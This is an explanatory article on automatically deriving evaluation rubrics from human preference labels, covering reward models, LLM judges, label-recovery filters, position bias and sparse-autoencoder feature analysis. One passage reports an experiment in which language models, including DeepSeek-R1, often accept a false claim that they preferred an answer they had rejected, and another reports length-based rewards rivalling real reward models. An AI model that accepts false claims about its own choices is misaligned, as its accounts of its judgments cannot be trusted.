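# Deriving Evaluation Criteria Automatically from Disagreements in Human Preference Labels

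## What preference labels record, and three kinds of disagreement

A preference label records which of two AI outputs for the same prompt a person liked better, but not why. Companies and researchers collect many such labels to train models and to rank them against one another. Since about 2024, researchers have been trying to recover the reasons behind these choices, or at least plausible candidates for them. They give the labelled outputs to a language model, or to a vision-language model (VLM), which also takes images as input, and have it write criteria. A criterion is a statement of one quality by which an output can be judged, such as "the answer commits to a recommendation" or "every object named in the prompt is visible".

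Experts can write criteria by hand, but this takes a lot of effort when each question needs its own set. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) deals with such a case, judging long research reports, where a good set of criteria for one question does not fit the next. An expert can pick the better of two reports with much less effort than it takes to write a new set of criteria. Criteria in plain words also have an advantage over a trained scoring network because people can read them, argue about them and remove some.

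### Two preference pairs

A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt, together with the label that records which one was preferred. The preferred output is called the chosen output, and the other is called the rejected output. The annotator is the person who gives the label. Some papers also use "annotator" for a model, but here it always means a human.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the MultiPref dataset in which a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response used 356 words and gave a numbered list of factors to consider, starting with style. The other said in 53 words that it depends on the individual's taste. An annotator who picks the long response may have wanted the detail, liked numbered lists, or skimmed both responses and taken length as a sign of effort, but the label is the same in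 each case.

Image pairs have the same form. In *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), a public dataset of more than 500,000 examples logged from a web application, each example contains a prompt, two generated images and a label marking the preferred image or a tie. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs for image editing, which also include the source image and the editing instruction.

*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) includes two images for a prompt that asked only for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. One image is attractive but adds a person. The other shows just the hat and the snowball, in the right arrangement. The paper uses the images to make a point about automatic scoring and gives no human label for them, but an annotator might prefer the image without the person, either because she was checking the prompt or simply because she disliked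 the person's face.

Besides omitting the annotator's reasons, a preference label doesn't show whether the chosen output is correct. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training from preferences, that the chosen output is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. The label often omits the strength of the preference too. Annotators may mark it on a scale of, say, eight steps from "A is far better" to "B is far better", but developers then reduce the mark to A or B before training.

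### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward model

The usual way of putting labels to work does without reasons altogether. It rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, whether between products or between teams in a tournament. Each output has a hidden score *r*, and the probability that an annotator prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

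P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *x* is the prompt and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%.

A reward model is trained on preference pairs to supply the score. Developers often build one by replacing the last layer of a trained language model with one that outputs a single number, according to a statistical treatment with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Training then minimises the average of −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ) over the dataset. If the chosen output leads by two points, the pair contributes a penalty of 0.13. If it trails by two points, the penalty is 2.13, so training adjusts the reward model mainly in response to the pairs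 it ranks wrongly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then adjust a second model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the formula's probabilities, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same prompt. The formula also gives each output one number, which puts all outputs for a prompt in a single ranking. Human preferences don't always fit such a ranking. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that preferences over complicated things can be intransitive (A over B, B over C, yet C over A) and that they have many dimensions, which the reward model reduces to one.

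Reducing preferences to a single number makes reward models hard to audit. A model that gave higher scores to bright, sharp pictures of people would output the same sort of number as one that scored whether the picture matched the prompt. The chef's hat example shows the risk, because HPSv3, a widely used image reward model, gave a high score to the picture with a person who wasn't in the prompt.

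### Judges and rubrics

A judge is a language model or VLM that follows written instructions to score outputs or pick between two of them, without first needing training on preference pairs. If the instructions only ask which output is better, the judge's standard stays implicit. Adding a rubric, which is a set of criteria used together, makes the standard explicit. Using the previous section's notation, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) represents the rubric's text as a term R, so the probability of preferring A depends on the prompt, the two outputs and R. Editing R can change the verdict without retraining the judge.

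The word "rubric" comes from educational measurement, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays consistently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, requires that a rubric's criteria be stated in words, explicitly organised and separable from each other, and that an evaluator be able to check each one independently and reproducibly. Much of what the literature calls a rubric would not meet the separability requirement. The survey also distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions, from atomic ones, which ask yes-or-no questions. For the chef's hat, an analytic rubric might award zero to four points for spatial arrangement, while an atomic rubric would ask whether the hat is behind the snowball.

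Rubrics also differ in how many prompts they cover. Kao and colleagues derive one global rubric and apply it to every prompt. Kan and colleagues train a model that writes a new rubric for each input, arguing that a realistic scene and a fanciful one call for different standards. Researchers also use different terms, sometimes calling a criterion a "principle" or a "rule" and a rubric a "constitution".

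### Three things called disagreement

"Disagreement" in preference data can mean a contrast between two outputs, a split between annotators, or a conflict between a judge and a label. These require different remedies.

The first kind of disagreement is the contrast within a pair. For example, one necklace answer is long and the other short, and a label favours one of them. A method that uses this contrast gives a model the prompt, both outputs and the annotator's choice, and has it propose a difference that could explain the choice. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* does this with a VLM. *CDRRM* (2026) first has a model profile each output, then derives the rubric from the differences between the profiles. These methods take the label as given and don't require two people to have disagreed.

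When annotators split over a pair, however, there is no single choice to explain, and any one explanation will be wrong for at least one of them. Four people labelled each pair in MultiPref, and Zhang and colleagues print the necklace question because its annotators disagreed. The standard practice is to keep only the majority choice. Lv and colleagues, for example, have at least three experts compare each pair of reports and use the majority's choice as the label. Some datasets leave out contested pairs. HelpSteer2 has three to five annotators per pair, and its original release excluded samples with high disagreement. When Kan and colleagues added their own image pairs to existing data, they kept a pair only if three experts were unanimous and the scores differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale.

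The Bradley-Terry formula shows how much information a majority vote discards. Suppose three out of four annotators prefer the long necklace answer. If a developer trains on all four labels, the best-fitting score difference for this pair is about 1.1 points, which corresponds to a 75% preference for the long answer. If the developer trains only on the majority label, a larger difference always fits better, so only the other pairs and the limits of training keep the predicted preference from approaching 100%. Derived criteria have the same defect, since a model that sees only the winning label will explain why long answers are good. The problem is worse when annotators split evenly. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reduced four annotators' labels to a majority vote in one of their datasets and broke ties at random, so for tied pairs the model had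 to find reasons for a label chosen at random.

Voting is a sensible way to resolve disagreements that come from annotators' mistakes. But Zhang and colleagues found that annotators more often disagree because they want different things, and voting handles those disagreements poorly.

The remaining kind of disagreement is between an existing judge and the human label. If a rubric for images has only two criteria, attractive lighting and sharp detail, a judge that follows it may well favour the picture with the uninvited person, while the annotator chose the other. A pair on which the current rubric favours the rejected output is called a misranked pair. Researchers use these conflicts to discard bad rubrics or to find missing criteria. *CDRRM* keeps a rubric only if a model that follows it reproduces the human label. The following sections call this check a label-recovery filter. *Auto-Rubric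 as Reward* applies the same check but allows up to five attempts at repair before discarding the rubric. Kao and colleagues instead collect misranked pairs, show them to a VLM along with the current rubric, and ask it which missing quality would explain the annotator's choice.

That question assumes that the rubric is missing something, which may not be true. The judge may have misread the image, the annotator may have clicked the wrong button, or the label may reflect a taste that most people do not share. Kao and colleagues allow for some of this by dropping any pair that has come up more than four times, since it may be noise or unlearnable. With several labels for the pair, one could often tell a mistake from a minority taste, but not after a vote has reduced them to a single label.

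Most current methods derive criteria from differences between the responses in a pair and from conflicts between a judge's verdict and the human label. Averaging the labels beforehand often removes disagreement between annotators.

### From principles to labels and back

Traditionally, people wrote rubrics. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) showed that a short written list could also steer the training of a model. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, wrote roughly ten principles. A model used them to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and then to compare pairs of answers. Its verdicts replaced human labels for harmlessness, but people still provided the labels for helpfulness. The team did this partly because people can learn little about what a model is being trained to do from tens of thousands of human labels, even published ones, since nobody can take in so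 many. In 2024 Findeis and colleagues reversed the procedure with Inverse Constitutional AI, where the task is to start from the labels and find a list of limited length that lets a language model reproduce as many of them as possible. Kao and colleagues extended the idea from text to images in 2026, as did *Auto-Rubric as Reward*.

### The working parts

Methods differ a good deal in detail, but most can be laid out as five steps, though not every method has all five.

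1. Propose. A language model or VLM looks at labelled pairs and writes candidate criteria, usually far too many and with a lot of repetition.
2. Select. A judge applies each candidate to a set of pairs and votes for one output, for the other, or for "not applicable". Coverage is the share of pairs to which the criterion applies. Accuracy is the share of those on which it favours the chosen output. A criterion about rhyme might have excellent accuracy and almost no coverage.
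3. Revise. Misranked pairs show where the rubric fails, and a model rewrites weak criteria or adds new ones.
4. Combine. If one criterion favours A and another favours B, something has to settle the matter. This is the combination rule, which may be a majority vote, a weighted sum, or a judge that reads the whole rubric and decides.
5. Test. The finished rubric goes to work on pairs that played no part in deriving it.

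Combining the criteria is the easiest step to overlook. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a list of criteria is not a decision rule, because it doesn't specify which criterion takes priority when two conflict. Any accuracy figure therefore measures a rubric, a judge and a combination rule together. A strong judge may agree with most of the labels without seeing any rubric, so the useful test is to compare the same judge's accuracy with and without one. Even a clear gain would not reveal the annotator's reasons. Findeis and colleagues warn that several different lists may explain the same labels equally well, and that a criterion may predict a person's choices even if that person never thought of it.

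## Prompting a model to explain why one output was preferred

The most direct way to derive a criterion from a preference pair is to show a model the labelled pair and ask why the chosen output was preferred. Given the necklace question with the long answer marked as chosen, the model might reply that a good answer lists concrete factors for the user to weigh. This requires no training and can start from a single pair. Published methods differ mostly in what the model writes before it states any criteria, and in how far it has to generalise from the pair it is shown.

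### From a labelled pair to candidate criteria

Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, extract criteria from the long chain of thought that DeepSeek-R1 writes before it answers. They show R1 two conversations in random order, tell it which one the user preferred, and ask it to explain why the user might have preferred that one. They then give R1 its chain of thought, without the final explanation, and ask it to list any objectively checkable rules the chain implies. In a third prompt, they give R1 the rules from all the pairs and ask it to merge duplicates, which leaves 1–2% of the original number. From 256 pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, they obtained 25 rules, including one that tells the assistant to check its answer against the context and avoid unsupported extrapolation.

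They chose the chain of thought because it is more detailed than the finished explanation. When they repeated the extraction on the explanations, the resulting rules agreed with the labels about equally well. A difference appeared only when they used the rules as part of the reward in training Llama-3-8B models. With GPT-4o as the judge, the model trained with rules from the chains of thought beat the starting model in 77.2% of comparisons, and the one trained with rules from the explanations did so in 75.9%. The request for objective rules only partly worked. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct used random sampling to check the same output against the same UltraFeedback rule 100 times, an average of 83.6% of its answers matched the majority answer, compared with a little over 50% for coin flips.

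When a model explains why one output in a pair was preferred, its explanation tends to be too specific to help judge answers to other questions. For example, it may say only that the chosen answer correctly called Zeus a myth. To avoid this, *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) prompts GPT-4.1-Mini to first list the explicit demands in the user's request, such as a length limit, and mark each as a "hard rule". The model then notes the concrete differences between the chosen and rejected outputs, and finally rewrites each difference as a "principle" that could apply in any domain. A criterion that still mentions a name, fact or topic from the pair counts as invalid.

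Hard rules follow from the request, so finding them doesn't require a preference label. If a user wants a character described in fewer than two paragraphs, the length limit is already stated. Only the principles depend on the label, and abstraction makes them generic. For that same request, a model that Liu and colleagues trained on such rubrics wrote principles about keeping a consistent tone and avoiding unnecessary elaboration, which would suit almost any piece of writing.

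In both of these designs, the model knows the winner before it has looked closely at either output, so it can simply search the loser for faults. *CDRRM* first has Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, diagnose each output separately on whichever of eight dimensions seem relevant, such as factual accuracy and conciseness. Each finding needs a pass or fail, a quotation from the output as evidence, and the part of the instruction it relates to. A second call compares the two diagnoses and writes the fewest rules that distinguish the outputs. The prompt for this call forbids the model to assume from any label which answer is better, but the form it has to fill in contains a field for the expected winner, so it is unclear how blind the comparison is. The label-recovery filter that follows certainly uses the label.

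Models or programs produced many of the labels in these text studies. The preferences in UltraFeedback come from a language model. Liu and colleagues used two reward models to rank the outputs in their science and medical data, and constraint-checking programs to label some of their instruction-following data. Criteria derived from such pairs explain machine judgments rather than human ones. Wang and Xiong also derived 20 rules from MT-Bench, which human experts labeled. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct checked the rules, individual rules averaged about 80% accuracy on MT-Bench and 76% on UltraFeedback. Wang and Xiong suggest that extraction works better on human labels, but the two datasets also differ in their questions and outputs, so the comparison doesn't establish this.

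### Deriving a rubric from image pairs

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (ARR) applies the same idea to images, with a VLM as the writer. The three main instructions in its prompt are to break the preference down into independent qualities, such as the presence of objects or their spatial layout, to phrase each quality as a yes-or-no criterion that a judge could apply to one image alone, and to avoid comparative wording. For the picture of the chef's hat and the snowball, "the hat is behind the snowball" would satisfy all three, whereas "the hat is placed more convincingly than in the other image" is comparative and does little more than repeat the label.

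The VLM writes five candidate rubrics for each pair. A separate call, the checker, applies the label-recovery filter to each one. A candidate that fails is rewritten using the checker's criticism. About 87% of candidates pass the first check and fewer than 4% never pass, so roughly one in ten pass only after rewriting. A last call merges all the passing candidates into a single numbered list, ordered from overall impressions to fine detail. The judge uses this list as its rubric for every prompt in the task. As few as 100 preference pairs were enough to produce it.

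The merged rubric is rather different from what the first prompt required. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rubric for text-to-image generation has ten themes with four tips each. Few of the tips are yes-or-no criteria; one, for example, is to evaluate framing, perspective and depth of field. Texture and micro-texture are separate themes. No theme covers whether the picture shows what the prompt requested, so the rubric contains nothing against the unrequested person in the chef's hat example. A judge using the rubric also reads the prompt and may mark the picture down anyway, but the lower score would not come from the rubric.

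### The same judge with and without a rubric

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports how often three judges agreed with human labels, first unaided and then with an ARR rubric. HPDv3 and the first part of MM-RewardBench2 contain images generated from text, and the other two test sets contain edited images.

| Judge | HPDv3 | MM-RewardBench2, text-to-image | MM-RewardBench2, editing | EditReward-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
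| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2 → 70.2 | 57.6 → 62.7 | 59.2 → 65.5 | 54.0 → 57.2 |
| GPT-5 | 72.4 → 76.1 | 70.5 → 74.7 | 73.8 → 77.5 | 57.5 → 61.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6 → 78.3 | 75.1 → 78.9 | 77.4 → 79.2 | 61.2 → 63.3 |

Every judge improved on every test, but only by 1.7 to 6.3 points. On EditReward-Bench, even the best combination disagrees with the human label on more than a third of the pairs.

The paper reports standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points over three runs, which probably understate the uncertainty. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 1.7 points from its own rubric in the table but 3.3 points in a separate experiment on HPDv3, where its accuracy rose from 75.9% to 79.2%. In that experiment, Gemini also reached 77.5% with a rubric from the much weaker Qwen3-VL-8B and 78.3% with one from GPT-5. Rubrics from other models therefore brought about half of the benefit or more, which suggests that the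 gain doesn't come only from Gemini using a rubric that reflects its own habits. Accuracy also rose with more candidates per pair. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge on HPDv3, it was 69.8% with one candidate, 70.2% with the usual five and 74.4% with twenty.

The table compares judges given a derived rubric with judges given none, and it is good evidence that a rubric improves these judges. But a sensible checklist written by someone who had never seen a preference label might have helped just as much, so the table is only weak evidence that the improvement came from the human labels.

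The results for text are more uneven. Liu and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the judge on ten test sets, where its accuracy averaged 64.9% without rubrics and 71.3% with rubrics from GPT-4.1-Mini. About 70% of the gain came from two of the sets. On one of these, which tests whether an answer follows precise instructions, accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. On a set of ordinary chat questions, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. A rubric seems to help most when the request contains something definite to check, and it can make a judge less accurate where it was already doing well.

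*CDRRM* has the clearest evidence that the work done before writing the criteria matters. An untuned Qwen3-8B judge averaged 76.4% over three benchmarks without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics from a generator trained on one-step explanations, and 85.8% with rubrics from a generator trained on contrasted diagnoses. The two generators had the same training setup.

Some of the gain from *CDRRM* may come from a second look at the outputs rather than from having written criteria. The generator is given both outputs of a test pair, without the label, before it writes the rubric for that pair. In one example, the user wants an executive summary of a website. One answer is short and complete, while the other is long, full of headings, and breaks off mid-sentence. The generator wrote two rules, one against answers that are cut off and one against unrequested headings and bullet points. A model that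 writes those rules has more or less judged the pair already. ARR's fixed rubric doesn't have this problem, and its gains are smaller.

### When the two images change places

A judge should reach the same verdict whichever image comes first. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* tested this on HPDv3 by running every pair in its original order and in reverse. Qwen3-VL-8B without aid matched 84.5% of the labels in the original order and 49.9% in reverse. The table gives the average accuracy over both orders, with the gap between them in brackets.

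| Judge | No rubric | ARR rubric | ARR rubric, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2 (34.6) | 70.2 (31.6) | 85.0 (10.3) |
| GPT-5 | 72.4 (32.6) | 76.1 (28.2) | 88.8 (9.3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6 (30.2) | 78.3 (27.8) | 90.8 (8.9) |

If anything, the gap understates the bias. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy when the chosen image comes first, *b* its accuracy when the chosen image comes second, and *p* the share of pairs whose original order puts the chosen image first. Then

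gap = (2p − 1)(a − b)

In a benchmark with perfectly mixed order, *p* is 0.5 and the gap is zero, even for a judge that always picks the first image. A gap of 34.6 points means *a* and *b* differ by at least that much.

The ordinary ARR rubric narrows the gap only slightly, by 2.4 to 4.4 points according to the paper's figures, although its text says 3.0 to 4.8. The paper calls this version "zero-shot", meaning that the rubric writer's prompt contains no worked human examples. The guided version adds a fixed set of examples from the training split of the same benchmark, each with a prompt, two images, the human preference and a written reason for it.

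The guided rubrics cut the gap by more than 20 points and raised Gemini's accuracy from 78.3% to 90.8%, while the ordinary rubric raised it by only 1.7 points. Human reasons may contain information that a model can't reconstruct from labels, a possibility the next section revisits using annotators' own written comments. The examples from HPDv3 may also teach the rubric writer what HPDv3's annotators tend to like, which might not carry over to other people's preferences. The experiment changed both things at once, so it can't separate these two explanations.

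### Why an explanation of a label is only a hypothesis

When the prompt includes the label, the model generates a reason that could justify it. This is a different and easier task than finding the annotator's actual reason, because two outputs nearly always differ in several ways.

Wang and Xiong print an example of R1's chain of thought for a question about what zoos and aquariums teach the public about conservation. The rejected answer opens with "Did you know". The chain of thought first describes this opening as something that might be engaging, and later as something that might seem less formal. In the finished explanation, it detracts from the answer's professionalism. If the label had favoured this answer, R1 could have given the engaging opening as a reason. Wang and Xiong's merged UltraFeedback list contains one rule that favours comprehensive detail and another that favours cutting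 redundancy. On the pairs where each rule separated the outputs, the first agreed with 78.6% of the labels and the second with 67.4%. Either rule could explain a label on the necklace question, depending on which answer won.

People can also be wrong about why they preferred something. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 participants compare AI answers and then justify their choices. In 200 trials, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the participant's choice, and participants failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant had picked an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which describes Lucifer itself as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Wu connects this result with an older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, in which people chose among four identical pairs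 of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned its position.

Wu also told fifteen language models, falsely, that they had preferred the answer they had just rejected. Nine of them almost always objected, but their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. In a second version, the earlier turn contained only the model's choice, and DeepSeek-R1, the model that Wang and Xiong used, accepted the false claim in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%. Deriving criteria resembles this second version because the model receives a verdict without reasons. The parallel is loose, since a model explaining someone else's choice has not made an earlier choice of its own, but the result does show that some models readily accept a label they are given.

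Some labels may have no stable reason behind them. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI conversations, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identified 44 cases in which one annotator gave the same answer to the same prompt two scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search included only differences of at least 15 points, so the count doesn't show how common such inconsistencies are. A model asked to explain a preference pair built from one of those scores would still produce a fluent explanation.

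A criterion derived from one pair of outputs is best treated as a hypothesis that annotators tend to choose outputs with a certain quality. Only other pairs can provide evidence for it.

### What the label-recovery filter lets through

*OpenRubrics*, *CDRRM* and ARR all use a label-recovery filter to try to remove bad explanations. This is reasonable because a rubric that leads a judge to the rejected output has failed to explain the label, but passing the filter is much weaker evidence that a rubric explains it correctly.

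Suppose that a judge agrees with the human label on 70% of pairs without any rubric. An empty criterion, such as "the better output is the one of higher quality", won't change its judgments, so the criterion will pass about 70% of the time. If a good criterion would pass 90% of the time, and half of the candidates are good and half are empty, then 56% of the criteria that pass will be good, only slightly more than the 50% before filtering.

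The pairs that the judge gets wrong on its own are much more informative. If its verdicts are repeatable, an empty criterion fails on all of them, so a criterion that passes on one must have changed the verdict. Recording the judge's unaided verdict first would take one more call per pair.

The 87% first-time pass rate in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* needs the same comparison. It is higher than any of the three judges' unaided accuracy on HPDv3, which is mildly encouraging, although the pairs were different. But the rubric writer knew the label, and a rubric can reveal the answer by describing the chosen image. If the winner shows a red barn, a criterion requiring a red barn will recover the label but be useless for the next prompt. *OpenRubrics* bans topic-specific detail, which protects against this better than the filter does.

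The filter also accepts or rejects each rubric as a whole, so several useless criteria can pass because of one good one. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark built from real Brazilian Portuguese chats, screens criteria one at a time. It removes those that nearly every model's answer satisfies or fails, those that run against the overall ranking of the models, and those on which GPT-4.1 gives inconsistent verdicts when it judges the same answer three times. This removed 34.9% of 12,920 generated criteria. *Prosa* is designed to rank models rather than explain human labels, but similar screening would catch an empty criterion that label recovery misses.

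The filter is probably also biased in which pairs it discards. In the example above, the judge disagrees with the annotator on 30% of the pairs, and these are most at risk because a pair is dropped if the explanation fails to change the judge's verdict. Some of these labels will be mistakes, and losing them does no harm. Others will come from people who wanted something the model gives little weight to, and a derived rubric ought to capture those preferences. This is an inference, since none of the three papers measures what the discarded pairs had in common.

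The closest measurement comes from a different setting. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) built pairs of customer-service conversations by instructing an AI agent to behave better in one and worse in the other, so each pair had an intended label. Two small language models then judged each pair, and a filter dropped it if either model disagreed with that label. Human annotators judged 150 of the pairs, and their majority agreed with the intended label on 110. The filter kept 104 pairs, and the majority agreed with the label on 88 of them. Of the 46 pairs it dropped, the annotators also rejected the label on 24 but endorsed it on 22.

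The filter made the data cleaner but also discarded a fifth of the labels that people agreed with. The annotators' average confidence rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2, which suggests that the discarded pairs were not much harder for people to judge.

ARR discards so few candidates that it can't lose much in this way. Its risk comes from rewriting, because a rewritten reason can pass the check even if it didn't matter to the annotator.

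## Finding predictive differences first and naming them afterwards

A language model shown which output won can nearly always give a reason for it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using the labels only in the last step. Its method, WIMHF, first finds the ways in which paired outputs tend to differ across a whole dataset. A language model then names each difference without being shown which outputs won, and a regression checks which differences predict the annotators' choices.

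### Turning a pair into a few differences

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, so that related texts get lists that lie close together. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* guide gives the list's length as 1,536 for text-embedding-3-small, the model used in WIMHF. Movva and colleagues embed both outputs and subtract one list from the other:

e_Δ = e_A − e_B

The subtraction removes much of what the outputs share. Both answers to the necklace question are about jewellery and gifts, so the remainder mostly reflects differences such as the numbered list. But people can't interpret the remainder directly, because no single number among its 1,536 represents lists or tone.

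A sparse autoencoder makes the remainder readable. An autoencoder is a neural network that converts its input into an intermediate list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the input from them. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt version. In a sparse autoencoder, only a few features can be nonzero for any one input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the reason for this restriction: a dataset may span many concepts, but a single text usually contains few, so each feature tends to end up representing one concept. Slightly simplified, the calculation is

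z = TopK( W₁ e_Δ + b₁ )

ê = W₂ z + b₂

Here *z* is the list of features, *ê* is the rebuilt difference, and TopK sets all but the strongest features to zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make *ê* as close as possible to e_Δ.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had already applied such networks to embeddings of scientific abstracts. WIMHF applies them to differences between outputs. It uses 32 features, about four of which are active (nonzero) for an average pair. The network uses the same 32 features for every pair in the dataset, so it learns differences that recur. A feature's sign shows which output has more of the quality. For the necklace pair, a feature for numbered lists might be +2 if the long answer is output A and −2 if it is output B.

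Using 128 features instead of the usual 32 didn't improve the prediction of labels, but on one dataset it increased the number of distinct features with reliable names from 24 to 72. The shorter list is therefore partly chosen for readability.

### Naming a feature and testing the name

To name a feature, Movva and colleagues give GPT-5 five pairs of outputs on which the feature is especially strong, along with their prompts. They ask GPT-5 to describe one concrete quality that distinguishes output A from output B in all five pairs. They repeat this with other examples until they have five candidate names.

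GPT-5-mini then tests each name on 300 other pairs where the feature is active. It marks each pair +1 if output A has more of the named quality, −1 if output B does, and 0 if neither does. The name's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. Movva and colleagues keep the best name for each feature, and drop the feature if the best name's correlation could easily be due to chance.

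Unlike the label-recovery filter, this test would catch a description that fits only the pair it came from, such as the red barn.

Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features got a name that passed. The average fell to 4.9 when Movva and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Even with the autoencoder, the names described the features only loosely, with a mean fidelity of 0.33 out of 1. A perfect score was impossible, however, because there were only three possible marks and the feature values were continuous. Movva and colleagues advise reading pairs with a range of feature values before relying on a name.

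### The regression and the change in win rate

The labels enter at the last step. For each named feature, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( α + βz + γℓ )

Here *z* is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count between the outputs, and σ is the sigmoid from the Bradley-Terry formula. The regression estimates α, β and γ from the labels. A positive β means that, among pairs with the same difference in length, annotators tend to choose the output with more of the quality.

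Since β is hard to interpret, they also report a change in win rate. For this they leave out pairs where the feature is inactive, and replace *z* with 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, write the result out in full:

change in win rate = average of [ σ(α + β + γℓ) − σ(α + γℓ) ]

The average runs over the remaining pairs, each with its own length difference.

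The change in win rate compares pairs where output A has more of a feature with pairs where output B does. Movva and colleagues randomise the order of the outputs, so the two cases should be near mirror images, and the win rate differs from 50% by about half the reported change. On LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text has a change of +19 percentage points, so the more formatted answer wins roughly 59.5% of the time at equal length, not 69%. Refusals have a change of −31 points, so a refusal wins about 34.5% of the time.

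### Why length needs a control

Without the length term, many features would get credit simply because they occur in longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a model with a reward that depended only on how close its output came to a target length. Its outputs beat the starting model's in 56% of comparisons on a question-answering dataset and 64% on a set of conversations. After training with an ordinary reward model, the figures were 58% and 63%. The judges were OpenAI models rather than people, and they may favour long answers themselves.

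Public rankings have the same problem. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) added length and Markdown features to the Bradley-Terry regression behind the LMArena ranking (then called Chatbot Arena). With these added, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length mattered far more than any of the Markdown features.

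Li and colleagues control for length by dividing the difference in length by the combined length of both answers, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a much bigger gap than 500 against 520. WIMHF controls for the plain difference in words, so the two gaps would count the same.

Controlling for length can also remove real effects of content. A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information, and the length term then absorbs part of the effect of features that describe this information. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may correlate with quality in ways their regression can't separate. So a small effect for "gives detail" in WIMHF's results doesn't show that annotators don't care about detail.

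### Measurable and expressed preferences

The first two steps don't use labels, so they can show what a dataset can measure before anyone pays for annotation. If every pair contained two long answers, no number of labels would show whether annotators like long answers. Movva and colleagues call the qualities on which paired outputs differ "measurable preferences" and the ones that predict labels "expressed preferences".

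The features found depend heavily on where the outputs come from. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions, to start conversations about values, but their features differ. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, and its features mostly concern style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers to each prompt with instructions to reflect diverse values, and the features are more about content, such as luxury or practical steps. Criteria derived from PRISM would therefore cover refusals much more than luxury, regardless of what its annotators think of luxury.

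An expressed preference can also mislead when taken out of context. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability is associated with a 34-point drop in win rate, although 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In one pair, a user wanted stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. Movva and colleagues think annotators rejected such answers because sustainability had little to do with the question. A criterion against mentioning sustainability would reproduce these labels but mark down good answers to questions about recycling.

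*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) offers two ways to bring context into the regression. The first lets a feature have a different effect in each subgroup, such as each topic or period. It was the only method that recovered the known differences between two groups of US bill summaries when those differences reversed from one period to the next. The second compares texts only within their own subgroup and gives rare subgroups more weight. When the relevant topics were rare, it scored 0.53 out of 1 for recovering the known differences, against 0.23 for the ordinary method. Either approach might catch the sustainability problem, but the researcher must specify the right subgroups in advance, and Xu and colleagues worked with single texts rather than preference pairs.

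### How well the features account for the labels

Movva and colleagues measured how well all the features together predict the labels, compared with the full embedding difference and a reward model trained from Llama-3.2-3B. They used AUC, which is the chance that a random pair where the annotator chose output A gets a higher prediction than a random pair where the annotator chose output B. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

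| Dataset | WIMHF features | Full embedding difference | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 |

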